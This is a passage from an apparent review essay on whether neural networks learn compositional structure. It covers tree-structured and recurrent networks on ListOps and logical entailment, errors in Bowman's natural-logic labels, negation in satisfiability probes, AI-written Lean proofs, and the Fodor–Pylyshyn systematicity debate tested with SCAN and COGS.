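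A network may gain little on English inference problems by finding the right tree. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea forced their network to use a balanced tree, which repeatedly pairs neighbours regardless of grammar, its accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from 72.9% to 71.5%. Tran and colleagues tested networks that ignore word order. The best of these scored below 59% on logical formulas but 77% on SNLI, the collection of English sentence pairs that Bowman helped create. If a network can solve that many problems from the words alone, only a small share of its training examples is left for learning how grouping works.

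### Balanced trees and fewer steps

The advantage of a balanced tree is speed. A network that merges neighbours in pairs, and keeps merging the results in pairs, needs only about nine rounds for 500 symbols, while an LSTM needs 500 steps. Its depth is logarithmic, so doubling the length of the string adds one round. Two papers from May 2026 explore how much such a network can do without looking for the right tree.

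Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, tried to make the choice of tree irrelevant. They designed a merging step that tends towards associativity. When merging is associative, merging *a* with *b* and then with *c* gives the same result as merging *a* with the merged *b* and *c*. They tested this step on 21 regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. One example is the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. To recognise these strings, it is enough to track whether each stretch has an odd or even number of 1s, and these results can be combined in any grouping.

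After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the network was 100% accurate on 18 of the 21 tasks at lengths of 41 to 500. An LSTM was 100% accurate on 15 and trailed the new network most on Cycle Navigation, where it scored 60.3%. The new network's lowest score was 96.0%, for recognising correctly matched brackets up to twelve levels deep, where the LSTM scored 82.1%. Training on strings of up to 100 symbols raised the new network's accuracy to at least 99.9% on the bracket task too.

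Unlimited nesting is harder. Suppose a balanced tree splits the earlier ListOps expression in the middle, with *MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5* on one side and *MIN(9, 7)), 4)* on the other. Neither half has a value on its own. The vector for the first half has to record that a maximum is under way, with 3 as its largest item so far, and that a sum inside it stands at 9. Deeper nesting means that a vector of the same size has to record more unfinished operations.

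Pert and colleagues trained their network on ListOps expressions with up to three levels. It averaged 74.7% on expressions with up to three levels and 45.9% on those with up to five. It beat an LSTM and several transformers but not two other networks with balanced trees, and none of the networks scored above 50% on expressions with up to five levels and nine items per list. Gaudreault and Mao (2026), in *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, found the same limit in a network whose merging step has no tendency towards associativity. Their network solved six of fifteen formal-language tasks, one more than an LSTM and four more than a transformer. It scored 99.7% on simple arithmetic without nesting but 36.4% with nested brackets, compared with 59.2% for the LSTM.

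Neither paper includes the formula task, but *Recursion in Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) had already tested a balanced tree on it, using the gated cell from Ordered Memory. Accuracy was 77.7% at eight operators and 57.5% at twelve. At twelve operators, a nearly identical cell had scored 80.9% when it worked from left to right and 93.1% with a learned tree. This is perhaps the best evidence that the grouping itself affects accuracy on this task, because the merging step hardly changes between these networks.

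The 2023 paper also combines the two approaches. Its network cuts the string into chunks of about 30 symbols, learns a tree within each chunk, and joins the chunks along a balanced tree. On ListOps expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, it ran in 0.3 minutes, compared with 38 for Ordered Memory. It also matched the best networks on formulas, scoring 93.4% at twelve operators. The chunks mainly reduce the computation needed for training. For testing, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea usually removed them and let the network search for a tree over the whole string, because a chunk can end in the middle of a phrase.

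## First-order entailment and negation in new places

Randomly generated formulas can contain clues that have little to do with logic. Suppose a network has to predict whether formula A entails formula B. A formula that is true in only a few situations entails more formulas than one that is true in many, and formulas built with *and* tend to be true in only a few. A network can therefore do better than chance by checking whether A's main connective is *and*, without working out what either formula means.

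Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, measured this clue in 50,000 random pairs. *And* was A's main connective in 35% of the pairs where A entails B, but in only 20% of the rest. To remove such clues, they chose formulas in groups of four, so that each formula occurs once in a pair with entailment and once in a pair without it. In their example, *p* entails *p or q*, and *(not p) and (not q)* entails *not q*, but neither entailment survives if the two conclusions trade places:

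| p | q | p | p or q | (not p) and (not q) | not q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

The first row shows that *p* doesn't entail *not q*, since *p* is true there and *not q* is false. The last row shows that *(not p) and (not q)* doesn't entail *p or q*.

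One formula of a pair no longer helps predict the answer by itself, because each formula appears with "yes" as often as with "no". One clue remained, which is that B tends to have fewer variables that are not in A when A entails B (1.25 on average, against 1.60 when it doesn't). This may be how a network that only averages the symbols' vectors reached 57.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

### Which networks detected entailment

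The training set had 100,000 pairs, with up to ten operators in each formula. Evans and colleagues tested the networks on new formulas of the same size, on formulas with 15 to 20 operators, and on 100 pairs based on examples in logic textbooks:

| Network | Given the tree? | Up to 10 operators | 15 to 20 operators | Textbook pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | no | 57.1% | 51.0% | 56% |
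| Transformer | no | 56.8% | 50.8% | 46.9% |
| Convolutional network | no | 59.7% | 52.6% | 54% |
| LSTM | no | 68.3% | 58.1% | 70% |
| TreeRNN | yes | 72.2% | 69.7% | 85% |
| Tree-shaped LSTM | yes | 77.8% | 74.2% | 75% |
| PossibleWorldNet | yes | 98.6% | 96.7% | 96% |

A convolutional network looks for patterns in short stretches of neighbouring symbols. This works well for images, where nearby points usually belong to the same object, but in a formula the two parts that an *or* joins may begin far apart. The LSTM did better on short formulas but lost ten points on long ones, while the TreeRNN lost less than three. The transformer was hardly better than guessing. So was the first one Shen and colleagues tried on Bowman's formulas, though later transformers did learn those formulas.

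The tree networks here have separate weights for each connective, so they learn something like a different *g* for each. They also gained the most when Evans and colleagues renamed the variables at random throughout training, so that the same problem might appear with *p* and *q* or with *a* and *b*. The tree networks improved by 7 to 15 points and the weaker networks by 2 or 3.

### How PossibleWorldNet works

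One can check whether A entails B by searching a truth table for a row where A is true and B is false, but the number of rows doubles with each added variable. Evans and colleagues designed PossibleWorldNet to imitate this search with a limited number of "worlds", each a list of random numbers.

In each world, every variable gets a vector, which the network computes from the world's random numbers using weights it has learned for that variable. The network then works up the tree, using the weights for each connective, until it has a vector for A and a vector for B. A small comparison layer *f* turns these two vectors into a number between 0 and 1. Finally, the network multiplies the numbers from all the worlds:

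P(A entails B) = f(A, B in world 1) × … × f(A, B in world n)

If *f* is close to 0 in even one world, the product is close to 0, just as one counterexample disproves an entailment. For *p* and *not q*, *f* should be close to 0 in any world that resembles the first row of the table above.

The network learns which vectors count as "true" and what *and* does only from the yes-or-no labels. All the worlds use the same weights, so adding worlds gives the network more cases to check without adding weights to learn. The error rate fell steadily as Evans and colleagues raised the number of worlds to 256.

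They also estimated the accuracy of checking randomly chosen rows of the real truth table. For the formulas with 15 to 20 operators, 32 rows would give about 75.9% and 256 rows about 97.2%. PossibleWorldNet's 96.7% is close to the 256-row figure, which supports their view that the network learned to treat the random numbers as something like truth values. On much larger formulas, whose truth tables average over 800,000 rows, it scored 73.4%, against 59.3% for the best of the other networks.

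This is a strong result about learning connectives, but the designers supplied both the tree and the definition of entailment, since multiplying over worlds is a soft version of "true in every case". An ordinary network would have to discover that method itself, and the rest of the table suggests that none of those tested did.

### Errors in the natural-logic labels

Propositional formulas have no quantifiers such as *all* or *some*. Bowman's experiment used sentences with quantifiers, but Mul raised nine objections to it. The most serious is that many of its labels are wrong.

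One pair is labeled as if *all turtles swim* entails *all (not warthogs) swim*, which would follow only if everything other than a warthog were a turtle. Another pair, *all turtles walk* and *all turtles (not move)*, is labeled independent, but the two sentences can't both be true because walking is a kind of moving. MacCartney and Manning's rules correctly give alternation for this second pair, by joining the forward entailment from changing *walk* to *move* with the negation from inserting *not*. Mul therefore suspects an error in Bowman's program rather than in natural logic. The program seems to have compared fragments of the two sentences, although the method requires comparing whole sentences at each step.

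To find out how common the errors were, Mul removed the sentences with *most*, which can't be expressed in first-order logic (the standard logic of *all* and *some*), and relabelled the rest with an automatic theorem prover. This changed 45.3% of the labels in the training set, and in every conflict Mul checked by hand, the old label was wrong. The TreeRNTN's 99.7% therefore measures how well it reproduced the labels of a program that was often wrong. Bowman had described the program's conclusions as valid.

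The networks also learned the correct labels. Mul generated new pairs in Bowman's language, again without *most*, and labeled them with the theorem prover. The TreeRNTN scored 98.4% and the TreeRNN 98.0%, only slightly below their scores in Mul's replication with the old labels, while the summing baseline fell from 93.0% to 78.0%. The faulty labels had apparently made word order and grouping matter less than they should. With correct labels, the evidence for the tree networks is stronger than it was in 2015, when the baseline trailed them by only about six points.

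### Sentences with two quantifiers

Mul's other objections include the short, rigid sentences, the treatment of *not all* as a single word, and the size of the training set, which covered 4.2% of all possible pairs. *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization* (Mul and Zuidema, 2019) addresses them with a new language. Its sentences have two quantifiers and a transitive verb, as in *all Europeans like some Italians*, and *not* can appear in four places. The five nouns are *Romans*, *Italians*, *Germans*, *Europeans* and *children*, and the four verbs are *love*, *like*, *hate* and *fear*. The language has about 40 million possible sentence pairs, and the training set contains about 30,000, less than 0.1% of them.

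The theorem prover determines which of the seven relations holds between two sentences by answering at most four questions: whether the first entails the second, whether the second entails the first, whether they contradict each other, and whether at least one must be true. In one pair, the first sentence is *all Europeans like some Italians* and the second is *not some Italians not like some Europeans*, which means that every Italian likes at least one European. The first entails the second because Italians are Europeans, so every Italian likes some Italian, who is also a European. To get this right, a network has to use the fact that Italians are Europeans twice, once for the people doing the liking and once for the people being liked.

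Mul and Zuidema mainly tested "Siamese" recurrent networks, in which two copies with the same weights each read one of the two sentences from left to right. A comparison layer like Bowman's then predicts the relation between the sentences. The networks get no tree or brackets.

| Network | Given the tree? | Accuracy on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Summing baseline | no | 51.3% |
| Simple recurrent network, without gates | no | 87.3% |
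| LSTM | no | 94.6% |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | no | 96.0% |
| TreeRNN | yes | 81.7% |
| TreeRNTN | yes | 94.1% |

The baseline scored 51.3%, which shows that the new task requires attention to order. It is less clear that the GRU is better at composition than a tree network. The recurrent networks' sentence vectors had 128 numbers, compared with 25 for the tree networks. The sentences also leave little grouping to discover, because their frame never changes and *not* always applies to the word right after it. The GRU's accuracy barely changed when Mul restored the brackets.

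The new design addresses most of Mul's objections. Its labels follow a complete logic, the baseline fails, and the networks see only a tiny share of the possible pairs. But the design drops *most*, *two* and *three*, although *most* is the only one that first-order logic can't express. Bowman's 2013 network failed completely when two quantifiers were kept apart during training, and the new design still doesn't test that condition.

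Mul also trained a simple classifier on the GRU's hidden states, the vectors it produces after each word. The classifier identified whether a *not* applied to the current word with 99.5% accuracy. It reached only 62.5% on monotonicity, often confusing words that can be replaced by a more general term with words that need a more specific one. Mul concludes that the GRU probably doesn't use monotonicity. That conclusion may be premature, because each *not* reverses the direction, which is down for *Romans* in *all Romans*, up in *not all Romans* and down again in *not all (not Romans)*. A classifier that only adds up clues can't compute such reversals, even if the hidden state contains all the clues and a later layer of the network combines them.

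### New lengths and new words

Each sentence has five words plus up to four *not*s. Mul trained the networks on sentences with at most two *not*s and tested them on sentences with three or four. The GRU fell from 100% in training to 51.9%, and the LSTM to 54.5%. The training sentences included *not* in every position and every pair of positions, but neither network could reliably handle three or four at once.

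The results were much better after training on lengths 5, 7 and 8 and testing on 6 and 9. The GRU scored 90.4% and the LSTM 88.8%, although the simple recurrent network got only 28.8%. Mul's explanation is that a network can learn from the gap at length 6 that other lengths exist. A simpler explanation is that the second test is easier, because six-word sentences are shorter than some in training and nine-word sentences have only one more *not* than the longest training sentences. Mul and Zuidema argue that the result can't come from memorising examples and filling the gaps between them, but the six-word sentences do require filling a gap, between lengths 5 and 7.

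For the test with new words, they gave the GRU fixed GloVe vectors, the kind that Bowman and colleagues used for SICK. After training, they replaced a word in the test sentences with one that wasn't in the training data, and gave the model only that word's vector. The new word always had the same relations to the other words as the one it replaced, so the correct labels didn't change.

| Original words | Replacement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
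|---|---|---|---|
| love | adore | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| hate | detest | 97.4% | 48.2% |
| Romans | Venetians | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Germans | Polish | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Germans | Spanish | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| All five nouns | Parisians, French, Polish, Eurasians, students | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| All five nouns | rabbits, rodents, cats, mammals, pets | 97.1% | 59.0% |

The sentences have the same structure in every row, so the drops in score come from word content. The GRU could infer from the vectors that Parisians are to the French roughly as Romans are to Italians, but it did much worse with rabbits and rodents. That isn't surprising, since four of its five training nouns name groups of people by where they come from. Still, scoring 86.7% with no familiar nouns is good evidence that the GRU had learned something about *all*, *some* and *not* that didn't depend on particular words.

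### Finding an assignment that makes a formula true

In entailment tests, a network picks one of a few labels. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025), networks were given a formula and had to write out an assignment of truth values that makes it true. For *(not a) and (b or c)*, one correct answer is "a false, b true". The network may leave out *c* because its value then makes no difference. Besides *and*, *or* and *not*, the formulas use *xor*, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, and *iff*, which is true when both parts have the same value.

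The existing dataset for this task also contained a shortcut, because the right-hand part of a formula was usually about twice as long as the left-hand part. A transformer trained on it scored 94.5% on similar formulas but only 56.6% on their mirror images, even though *a and b* means the same as *b and a*. Langedijk and colleagues removed the imbalance by swapping the two sides at random.

They compared four networks for reading the formula, using the same kind of transformer to write the answer each time. The four were an ordinary transformer, a transformer that receives each symbol's position in the tree, an LSTM, and a graph network in which each symbol exchanges information only with its neighbours in the tree.

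| Reader | New formulas of familiar length | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94% | 66% |
| Transformer with tree positions | 91% | 77% |
| LSTM | 90% | 75% |
| Graph network | 87% | 72% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an average formula is true under half of all complete assignments. The more demanding test was to leave one combination out of the training data and see whether the network could still handle it:

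| Combination missing from training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *not* applied to *or* | not (a or b) | large drop for every network |
| *not* applied to *and* | not (a and b) | large drop for the ordinary transformer |
| *not* applied to *xor* | not (a xor b) | large drop for the ordinary transformer |
| *not* applied to the variable *b* | not b | little or no drop |
| a negated part on the left of *and* | (not a) and c | little or no drop |
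| *xor* inside *and* | (a xor b) and c | little or no drop, except for the graph network (76%) |
| a negated part inside *iff* | (not a) iff b | little or no drop |

In many cases Langedijk and colleagues rewrote each formula as an equivalent one without the combination, for example *(not a) and (not b)* in place of *not (a or b)*, instead of deleting it. This kept the correct answers and the size of the training set the same. Accuracy on formulas without the missing combination didn't suffer. When no combination was missing from training, every network scored at least 97.5% on a set of short formulas built around these combinations, so the combinations aren't difficult in themselves.

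### Why *not* was the hard case

*Not (a or b)* is true only when both variables are false. When this combination was missing from training, no network could solve even this formula. The transformer with tree positions output "a true, b false", which makes *a or b* true and its negation false.

*And* is easier to extend to new parts. To make *A and B* true, a network can find an assignment for A and a compatible one for B, and put them together. *Not* allows no such reuse. An assignment that makes *a or b* true is one to avoid, and there are three of them, so knowing one doesn't reveal the single assignment that makes it false. The network would have to represent all the assignments that satisfy the inner part, or else use a rule that moves *not* inward:

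- *not (a or b)* becomes *(not a) and (not b)*
- *not (a and b)* becomes *(not a) or (not b)*
- *not (a xor b)* becomes *a iff b*

The rule is different for each connective. A network can learn the three rules as unrelated facts, in which case it won't learn any rule that is missing from its training. This fits Langedijk and colleagues' conclusion that the transformers learned a specialised negation for each connective rather than a general one.

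In its wrong answers, the ordinary transformer often behaved as if *not* weren't there, and answered *not (e and b)* by making both variables true. The LSTM wrongly answered *not (e or c)* with "e false" alone, which means *c* could still be true. That would be a correct answer to *not (e and c)*, so the LSTM may have used the rule for *and* in the wrong place, though a single answer is weak evidence.

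Adding structure helped with two of the three negations. These are the results on simple examples, each time after training without the combination in question:

| Formula | Transformer | Transformer with tree positions | Graph network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (e and b) | wrong | right | right | right |
| not (a xor b) | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| not (a or b), or the same with other letters | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

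Tree positions raised accuracy on negated *xor* overall, despite the failure on the simplest example. But the LSTM, which has no access to the tree, was the best of the four on that combination. Langedijk and colleagues infer that reading symbols in sequence is itself a useful bias. This bias is not reliable, since an LSTM did badly on the earlier splits that moved negated parts to new positions. The earlier LSTM also lacked an advantage that this one had, because here the transformer writing the answer could look back at the LSTM's output for every symbol.

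PossibleWorldNet has another kind of structure that might help. It evaluates a formula in one world at a time. In each world, the part inside the brackets is either true or false, so *not* can do the same thing whatever that part is. But Evans and colleagues didn't leave out any combination of connectives, so their experiment can't show whether the network would pass this test.

### Computer-checked proofs

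The networks in these experiments are tiny. The largest that Langedijk and colleagues trained has about 1.8 million weights. The AI systems of 2026 are vastly larger and can carry out long logical derivations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. The proof has a version in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to obtain a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean.

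A system couldn't have memorised these proofs, because they were new. It also couldn't have relied on word content alone, since Lean would reject a step that misplaced a *not* or confused *every* with *some*. The millions of lines such systems have written are therefore evidence that neural networks can reason with negation, despite the failure on *not (a or b)*.

But a network makes an enormous number of passes to produce a finished proof, while the experiments above measure what a network does with a whole formula before it writes anything. As with the nested ListOps problems, writing out the steps leaves less for any single pass to do. A system given *not (a or b)* can write *(not a) and (not b)* on the next line and continue from there, so applying the rule that the small networks lacked becomes a written step in the derivation.

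A checker can also make up for unreliable steps. Suppose a network finds a valid next step only one time in ten, but can submit fifty attempts to Lean. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Without a checker, a network that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a thousand-step proof with no errors less than once in 20,000 tries. A correct proof therefore shows that the whole system is reliable, but not how much of that reliability comes from the network understanding each line and how much comes from retrying.

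Translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal code bears more directly on sentence meaning. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs is changing mathematics. A translator has to distinguish *every number is smaller than some number* from *some number is larger than every number*, which use nearly the same words but mean very different things. Lean is less help here, because it can check the proof of a mistranslated theorem without detecting the mistranslation. Good translations are therefore evidence that a system can recover structural meaning, but they don't show how, since the system can draft a translation, reread it and revise it.

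Researchers can test the effect of removing a single combination from the small networks' training data. Langedijk and colleagues consider this infeasible for the largest models, since it would mean training each one seven times. They propose looking for small networks whose internal states resemble a large model's on the same task, and using them to predict where the large model will fail.

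## Familiar commands in new combinations

The networks that failed on *not (a or b)* had trained on *not* and on *or*, but never on *not* applied to *or*. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 criticism of neural networks would lead one to expect this kind of failure. Their argument set off a debate about the mind and later inspired some of the most widely used tests of whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways.

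### The systematicity argument

Any English speaker who understands *John loves the girl* also understands *the girl loves John*, whereas someone who had learned English from a phrasebook might understand only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic in the same way, and that a theory of the mind should explain why.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that thoughts have parts. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, arranged by a rule, then anyone who can have it already has everything needed for the thought that the girl loves John. They call systems of this kind "Classical" and contrast them with "Connectionist" ones, then the usual name for neural networks. Both have states that represent things, but only the Classical theory requires those states to have parts that combine.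 A network can be wired to represent both thoughts, but it is just as easy to wire one that represents only the first. So even if a particular network is systematic, the fact that it is a network doesn't explain why.

A connectionist could respond by building a network whose states do have combinable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn would then regard it as a symbol system running on simulated neurons. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

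The main connectionist reply is that networks can have structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that Fodor and Pylyshyn assume connectionists do without structure, when many were trying to build it in. Paul Smolensky, for example, proposed multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role and adding the results. The total for "John loves the girl" then differs from the total for "the girl loves John", although no separate part of either total is the symbol "John". It remained unclear whether such models met the challenge, as *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) complains. Other critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

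The second half of the dilemma matters less for the question of what networks learn. If a network came to implement a symbol system just by training on examples, that would disappoint someone who wanted a rival theory of the mind, but the network would clearly have learned to compose. Experiments can test the first half.

### SCAN and the verb *jump*

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the test that most later work builds on. A network reads a command in very simple English, such as *jump twice*, and writes out the matching actions, here JUMP JUMP. The language has 13 words and six actions. Every command has exactly one correct answer, which follows from rules like those in Montague's equation. For example, the meaning of *x twice* depends only on the meaning of *x*.

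In the hardest test, the training data contain *jump* only as a command by itself. The other verbs, *walk*, *run* and *look*, appear in every kind of command. The network then has to carry out commands such as *jump around left after jump twice*:

| Part of the command | Rule | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| *jump* | learned from the single-word command | JUMP |
| *jump twice* | do it two times | JUMP JUMP |
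| *jump around left* | turn left, then do it; four times in all | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| the whole command | do the part that follows *after* first | JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |

Only the first row is specific to *jump*. A network could learn the other three rules from *walk twice*, *run around left* and *look after walk*.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent network, five times each. In each variant, one network reads the command and a second writes the actions. These are the scores of the best variant on each test, and of the one that did best overall:

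| What the training data leave out | Best on this test | Best overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of the commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| *turn left* in longer commands | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| *jump* in longer commands | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The same network architecture can score almost 100% or almost zero on the same language, depending on which commands the researchers hold out of training.

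The success on the random split is less surprising given how SCAN's commands are built. Of the 20,910 commands, all but 102 consist of two shorter commands joined by *and* or *after*, and the shorter ones come from those same 102. Even a small random sample therefore includes nearly all the shorter commands. After training on only 4% of the language, the network got about 93% of the test commands right. This is still an impressive result, but the network mostly had to join two shorter commands it had already seen.

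The network's success with *turn left* had little to do with systematicity. The phrase appeared in training only by itself, but the action LTURN appeared constantly, because *walk left* means LTURN WALK. The action JUMP never appeared next to another action. Even with *turn left*, the network made strange errors. In a typical run, it correctly carried out *jump right and turn left twice* but not *jump right and turn left*.

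Lake and Baroni also compared the hidden states with which the network represents whole commands, using a similarity scale on which 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The vector for *run* was close to those for *look* (0.73) and *walk* (0.65), but the closest vector to *jump* was *run*, at only 0.15. The network hadn't learned to represent *jump* like the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them carried over to *jump*.

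Accuracy improved only gradually as the networks saw more examples of *jump* in longer commands. It was 38.3% with eight such examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Someone who has grasped the rule for *twice* doesn't need 32 examples of a new verb. The networks instead generalise in a way that *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes as "fuzzy, similarity-based".

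Longer commands contain no new words, so they were difficult for a different reason. *Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice* needs 25 actions, and the training data include both halves in other commands. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to write the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got most of the longest sequences wrong.

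The problem with new words also appears outside SCAN. In a small English-to-French experiment, Lake and Baroni taught a network that *I am daxy* is *je suis daxiste*, repeating the sentence 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated one of eight sentences like *you are daxy* and *he is not daxy*. It got all eight right with *tired*, which had appeared in many different training sentences.

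The *jump* test may not be fair. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, point out that a learner who has never seen *jump* with an adverb could reasonably conclude that *jump twice* isn't a valid command. People don't conclude this, but they already know many verbs. The network has only three other verbs to learn from, which isn't much evidence that verbs form a category.

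Success on SCAN can be misleading too. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so that a network reads the actions and produces a command. Networks that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other. In the original direction, each action depends very little on the actions around it, unlike the words of an English sentence, so a simple network can do well without much composition.

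### Keeping syntax and meaning apart

If *jump* fails because the network doesn't treat it as a verb, one remedy is to stop the network from tying what it learns about *twice* to particular verbs. Russin and colleagues did this by giving each word two vectors, which the network processes in separate streams.

The first vector, *m*, depends only on the word itself, so the *m* for *jump* is the same in every command. The second, *h*, comes from LSTMs that read the words before and after it, but not the word itself. The *h* for *jump* in *jump twice* is therefore exactly the same as the *h* for *walk* in *walk twice*. To write action number *i*, the network uses only the *h* vectors to compute a weight α for each word, and then mixes the *m* vectors in those proportions:

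d_i = α_i1 m_1 + α_i2 m_2 + …

A simple classifier turns *d_i* into an action. For *jump twice*, the weights should fall almost entirely on the first word at both steps, so the output is JUMP JUMP. The weights determine how much each word contributes at each step, while the *m* vectors carry the information about which action to output. If the network has learned to put the weight on the first word at both steps for *walk twice*, and has learned that *jump* means JUMP, it has nearly everything it needs to carry out *jump twice* correctly.

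Russin and colleagues call the two streams "syntax" and "semantics", but their "semantics" covers only word content. The word *twice* has no action of its own, and it contributes to the meaning by affecting the weights. Their "syntax" stream therefore also carries much of the structural meaning.

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2020), in *Systematicity in a Recurrent Neural Network by Factorizing Syntax and Semantics*, report these average scores:

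| Network | Random split | Longer sequences | *turn left* | *jump* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU with attention | 100% | 18.1% | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Two separate streams | 100% | 15.2% | 99.9% | 78.4% |
| Two streams, but *m* also depends on the other words | 99.3% | 13.1% | 99.4% | 42.3% |
| Two streams, but *h* also affects the output directly | 99.3% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 88.7% |

The separation helped a great deal with *jump* but did not help with longer sequences. The gain on *turn left* is smaller than it looks, because Lake and Baroni's best network had already reached 90.3%.

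In the third row, the meaning vectors also take in the rest of the command. This gives the network more capacity, but accuracy on *jump* falls by nearly half. When the *m* for *walk* in *walk twice* already contains the word's context, it doesn't help the network handle *jump* in the same context.

The score of 78.4% is an average over 25 runs that varied widely. The median was 91.0%, so most runs did very well and a few failed badly. One possible reason is that the separation isn't complete. The *h* for *twice* still depends on the word before it, and the network never trained on cases where that word is *jump*. Li and colleagues reached 98.8% in 2019 with a very similar design, so the instability doesn't seem to be inherent in the idea. But their network also did poorly on longer sequences (20.3%).

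These results seem to support Fodor and Pylyshyn's first point. Nothing in particular made an ordinary network treat *jump* systematically, and the network that came closer did so because its designers had built in a separation between the contents of a command and the way they combine.

### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training but kept a standard transformer design, with about 1.4 million weights. They presented the result as an answer to the 1988 challenge.

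The transformer trains on 100,000 short episodes, and each has its own invented language. The input contains a set of worked examples followed by a new instruction to carry out. In the language that Lake and Baroni reserved for testing, the outputs are coloured circles:

- *dax* is RED, *wif* is GREEN and *lug* is BLUE.
- *fep* repeats what comes before it three times, so *dax fep* is RED RED RED.
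- *blicket* puts its second neighbour between two copies of its first, so *wif blicket dax* is GREEN RED GREEN.
- *kiki* swaps the order of its two sides, so *dax kiki lug* is BLUE RED.

The network is given only examples, not these rules. For *wif blicket dax kiki lug*, it has to work out *wif blicket dax* first and then put BLUE in front, which gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The words mean something else in the next episode, so memorising that *dax* is RED doesn't help. To do well in every episode, the network has to learn word meanings from the examples and combine them. Its weights stay fixed during testing.

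Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the instructions correctly. The network from the best of ten training runs got all of them right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% when it chose among answers in proportion to their probability. The perfect score is stronger evidence of compositional ability than the 82.4%, which is close to the human score partly by design. The training data included the kinds of errors people make, at roughly human rates.

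They also applied the method to SCAN and to COGS, a later test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For both tests, they kept the grammar fixed and shuffled the word meanings from episode to episode.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on many episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, *jump* | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, *around right* | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, *opposite right* | 0% | 99.9% |
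| COGS, familiar words in new positions | 93.9% | 99.1% |

On SCAN's longer sequences, and on the COGS sentences with new structures, the network trained on many episodes got everything wrong.

An obvious objection is that this training teaches the skill it is supposed to demonstrate. In every episode, the network has to use a word it has seen in a few examples in a new combination, and the *jump* test requires the same thing. Lake and Baroni largely accept this. They write that the method doesn't automatically cover kinds of generalisation the network wasn't trained on, and the network's scores of zero on longer sequences and new structures support this. They also agree that no child learns by working through thousands of related grammars, though they point out that children get better at learning words as they grow.

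This shows that an ordinary network, with no symbols built in, can be systematic, at least with new words. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a reason to expect systematicity, and here the reason is that two researchers designed the training to produce it. To explain human systematicity in the same way, one would have to show that ordinary experience provides similar practice.

### Variety in the training data

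Ordinary data might provide some of that practice if they are varied enough. In 2022, Patel and colleagues added more verbs to SCAN, and transformers became nearly perfect on *jump* without any special training method. Having enough other verbs in the data apparently leads the network to learn what verbs have in common.

Moisio and colleagues asked whether the same holds for structures. COGS has a well-known case on which transformers fail. In training, a noun phrase that contains a prepositional phrase is always an object, as in *Noah ate the cake on the plate*. In the test it is the subject, as in *The pizza in the oven burned*. Many researchers had concluded from such failures that transformers find new structures inherently harder than new words. Moisio and colleagues suspected that the data were to blame, since COGS has about 400 nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase. They added other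 kinds step by step and never put the tested combination into the training data:

| Training data (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy on *The pizza in the oven burned* and similar |
|---|---|
| Original structures, with extra sentences to match the largest set in size | 1.7% |
| Phrases like *a dog eating a bone*, as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases, as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
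| Relative clauses, as in *a mouse that walked* | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

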